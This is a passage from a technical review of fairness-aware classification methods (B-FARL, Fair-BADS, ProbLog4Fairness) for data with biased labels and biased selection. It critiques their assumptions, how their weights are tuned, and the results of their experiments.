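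Ideally, according to Zhang and colleagues, the remainder vanishes, but a single γ usually cannot make both brackets zero. In the same group, where b = 0.4, the first bracket is zero at γ = 0.18 and the second at γ = 0.60. This does no harm when the loss counts plain errors. The two penalties then always add up to 1, so at γ = 1.43, where the brackets are equal, the remainder is the same for every classifier. With the cross-entropy (logistic) loss that Zhang and colleagues used, the penalties don't add up to a constant, so the remainder can affect which classifier is chosen.

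### Tuning the weights without fair labels

Instead of searching over values of α, Zhang and colleagues tune w and β by meta-learning, in which the training process learns its own settings along with the model. Each round has three steps:

1. With the current w and β, take one trial step that changes the model to lower the B-FARL loss on a small batch of training data.
2. Keep the trial model and change w and β to lower the same loss.
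3. Train the actual model with the new w and β.

The second step would normally need independent evidence about which weights are better. Here it reuses the biased training data, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe a validation set with fair labels or a limit on the weights.

This is a serious weakness because the loss is linear in w and β. Its slope in w is the average loss on the recorded labels, which is never negative with cross-entropy, so a downhill step lowers w. Its slope in β is minus the average loss on mismatched labels, so a downhill step raises β. The trial model also depends on the weights, but this indirect effect is small when the trial step is small. Taken literally, the procedure therefore lowers w and raises β every round, whatever the flip rates are, with no minimum at which to settle. In the example where the other group needs a negative β, tuning would move its β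 in the wrong direction.

In practice, the number of rounds and the step size limit how far the weights drift, so the method can still perform well if training stops at a good point. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests fits this reading. On COMPAS, accuracy and the ratio of the groups' positive rates both improved as the overall size of β rose from about 0.2 to 0.95. As β grew further, the ratio kept improving but accuracy fell. An analyst without fair labels could not tell where that fall began.

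### The 2021 experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested B-FARL on Adult (30,717 people), German Credit (900) and COMPAS (6,492). They treated the original labels as fair, added bias only to the training data, and averaged the results over ten random splits, each with 10% of the dataset held out for testing. They measured F1, the equal-opportunity gap and the ratio of the lower positive prediction rate to the higher one. They compared B-FARL with two methods that use fairness constraints, with group-weighted peer loss, and with CORES², a method for label noise that ignores groups.

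The first experiment fixed σ at 1.1 and raised the average of the four flip rates from 0.1 to 0.5. B-FARL generally had the highest F1, though on Adult its score was close to that of group-weighted peer loss. The fairness-constrained methods had smaller gaps but lower F1, which fell as the noise increased. The theory does not cover the top of this range. If four rates average 0.5, the two rates in at least one group add up to one or more, so that group's labels either carry no information about the fair labels or are negatively correlated with them. A steady F1 at that level may reflect what the model learned from the other group, but the loss cannot have corrected the noise in both.

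In the second experiment, they fixed the flip rates and raised σ from 1.01 to 1.1. B-FARL again had the highest F1 on all three datasets, and the results showed no clear decline as selection increased. But the selection was mild. A group with half its members qualified lost at most about 17% of its positives. The flip rates alone raise the true chance of being qualified that a member of the protected group needs for an ordinary classifier to accept them from 0.50 to 0.64. Adding selection raises this threshold only to 0.65 at σ = 1.01 and 0.68 at σ = 1.1, so a method that ignored selection completely would have been at little disadvantage. The experiment doesn't show how well B-FARL works when a group has lost half its positives.

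The two groups had the same pair of flip rates in reverse, so the group-weight formula gives 1.43 for both. Weighting the groups therefore cannot explain B-FARL's advantage here, but using separate β values or stopping training at a lucky point could.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the methods on ten simulated datasets of 2,000 people without bias, to check for overcorrection. The values after ± are standard deviations:

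| Method | F1 | Equal-opportunity gap | Positive-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5% ± 1.3 | 0.6 points ± 0.6 | 95.1% ± 4.1 |
| B-FARL | 98.5% ± 1.6 | 0.7 points ± 0.7 | 95.4% ± 3.8 |
| Group-weighted peer loss | 99.0% ± 0.7 | 1.1 points ± 0.8 | 94.4% ± 4.5 |
| CORES² | 94.9% ± 2.2 | 0.9 points ± 0.5 | 95.1% ± 4.1 |

B-FARL did no visible damage, but ordinary training was already almost perfect on this easy problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that group-weighted peer loss overcorrected, although its lead in F1 and its larger gap are within the variation between datasets. The original Adult data, where Wang and colleagues found a clear downside, would have been a harder test.

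The gain in speed is clearer. B-FARL took 0.83 minutes to train, CORES² took 2.32 and group-weighted peer loss took 20.51.

The choice of datasets weakens the other results. In COMPAS, the "fair" labels are records of rearrest, which are a leading example of label bias. The German Credit test set has only 90 people, about 28 of them women, so one changed prediction can move the women's true positive rate by more than three percentage points.

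### Assumptions about features and missing people

Zhang and colleagues assume that features are independent of group, and suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. If the assumption fails and the groups' true base rates differ, equal values of w and β give each group a cutoff at its own base rate. The cutoff would be a true chance of 0.2 for a group with a base rate of 20%, and 0.5 for a group with a base rate of 50%. Better weights could fix this, but finding them requires knowing the flip rates and base rates, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

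All these losses also assume that flip rates don't vary with features, which a penalty on exam scores, for instance, would violate. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption in *Fair Classification with Instance-dependent Label Noise*. They used a causal definition of fairness, modelled the noise together with the causal relations in the data, and tested their method on real datasets with artificial noise.

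Treating selection as part of the flip rate is less harmful for peer loss than for a cutoff correction. Mutual contamination doesn't change which classifier has the lowest balanced error, so selection by outcome changes the size of a group's peer loss but not which classifier minimizes it. Peer loss computed within a group can therefore be used when people are missing from the data because of their outcomes, even though Liu and Guo designed it only for flipped labels.

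The combined rate ε gives the wrong group weight. For the group with r = 0.5, σ = 1.1, θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0.05, a weight of 1.57 restores the group's full contribution to the total loss. The flip rates alone give 1.43, and using ε = 0.375 in place of θ⁻ gives 1.74. B-FARL's training procedure tunes the weights freely and uses none of these numbers, so the formula for ε only supports the argument for the method.

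### Selecting data with a small fair sample

After working on B-FARL, Yixuan Zhang helped develop Fair-BADS, which draws on the kind of independent evidence B-FARL lacked. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumes a small dataset with fair labels and uses it to learn a weight for every training case. For each group, Fair-BADS maintains 20 candidate solutions, each with a full set of model parameters and case weights. It adjusts the candidates to fit the weighted training data and the fair dataset, and also pulls the two groups' candidates towards a common centre.

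They tested it on photographs of faces, predicting gender after adding label bias of two strengths. The table compares ordinary training with the version of Fair-BADS that measures distance to the centre by the Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving one distribution onto another. Gaps are in percentage points, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | Bias | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Fair-BADS | Equal-opportunity gap, ordinary | Equal-opportunity gap, Fair-BADS |
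|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.2 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| UTKFace | 0.4 | 77.0% | 78.7% | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| LFW-A | 0.2 | 88.4% | 90.2% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| LFW-A | 0.4 | 82.1% | 85.9% | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| FairFace | 0.2 | 71.6% | 71.8% | 19.8 | 16.5 |
| FairFace | 0.4 | 65.6% | 66.2% | 40.2 | 35.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases, but the equal-opportunity gap narrowed in only three. The improvement on LFW-A was unusually large. When the researchers had no fair sample, they used predictions from CLIP, a model trained on other images and captions. On LFW-A with the stronger bias, this gave an accuracy of 84.7% and a gap of 9.5 points. This result depends on CLIP's predictions being fair.

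Fair-BADS does not model selection bias, and its experiments don't include any. Weighting cases could in principle correct for people missing from the data, as reweighing does, but the fair sample would have to be representative as well as correctly labelled. The method's definition of a fair distribution also keeps the assumption that features are independent of group.

### Writing the bias as explicit rules

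In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) ask the analyst to write a program describing how the bias arose. The program is in ProbLog, a language in which logical rules hold with stated probabilities. For label bias, it has two main rules. One gives a positive label to a person who deserves it if no negative bias occurs, and the other gives a positive label to a person who doesn't deserve it if positive bias occurs. The flip rates are the probabilities of negative and positive bias, which are set separately for each group.

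A neural network predicts each person's true chance, and the program converts it into an observed chance. With θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0.05, a prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.61. Training compares 0.61 with the recorded label and adjusts the network. After training, the analyst drops the conversion and uses the network's predictions directly. Unlike peer loss, this method recovers true chances, so the analyst can apply any cutoff.

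These losses require the flip rates as an input. If the rates are learned along with the network, many combinations of the two fit the data equally well, and some of the resulting classifiers are biased. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that estimating θ⁻ to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 184 protected-group members whose fair label is known to be positive. If only a tenth of the group has a positive fair label, finding that many means relabelling about 1,840 people. In their simulations, small errors in the rate did little harm.

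Rules can also preserve a real difference between groups. In simulated data where the fair labels depended on group, the method removed the added bias and kept the real difference, while methods that enforce equal positive rates removed both.

For a more realistic test, Adriaensen and colleagues used records of 856 students. The records included both the actual exam results and the guesses of annotators whom earlier researchers had primed against male students. When trained on the guesses, the method predicted the actual results with a higher F1 than the competing corrections, but it had an advantage because they estimated its flip rates from the actual results. Simpler programs, such as one that assumed nobody received an undeserved pass, had a higher F1 than the full program. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, which left little data for estimating how often a fail became a pass.

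They corrected labels for whether a person's mouth was slightly open in photographs of celebrities. Training on the cleaned labels instead of the originals improved F1 by 10.18%. The rules recovered part of that gain, and more of it when the program let the error rate depend on three attributes, such as smiling and blur, than when it used one. Letting the error rate depend on attributes like these is a practical way to relax the assumption that flip rates depend only on group.

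Adriaensen and colleagues provide templates for label bias, mismeasured features and historical disadvantage, but not for selection bias. Their rules change the label or features of people already in the data, whereas selection determines who is in the data. An analyst could add a rule for how people enter the dataset and train on the observed chance from the four-rate model. The analyst would then need one more number for each group, the ratio s₁/s₀, and could not get it by relabelling the people in the dataset.
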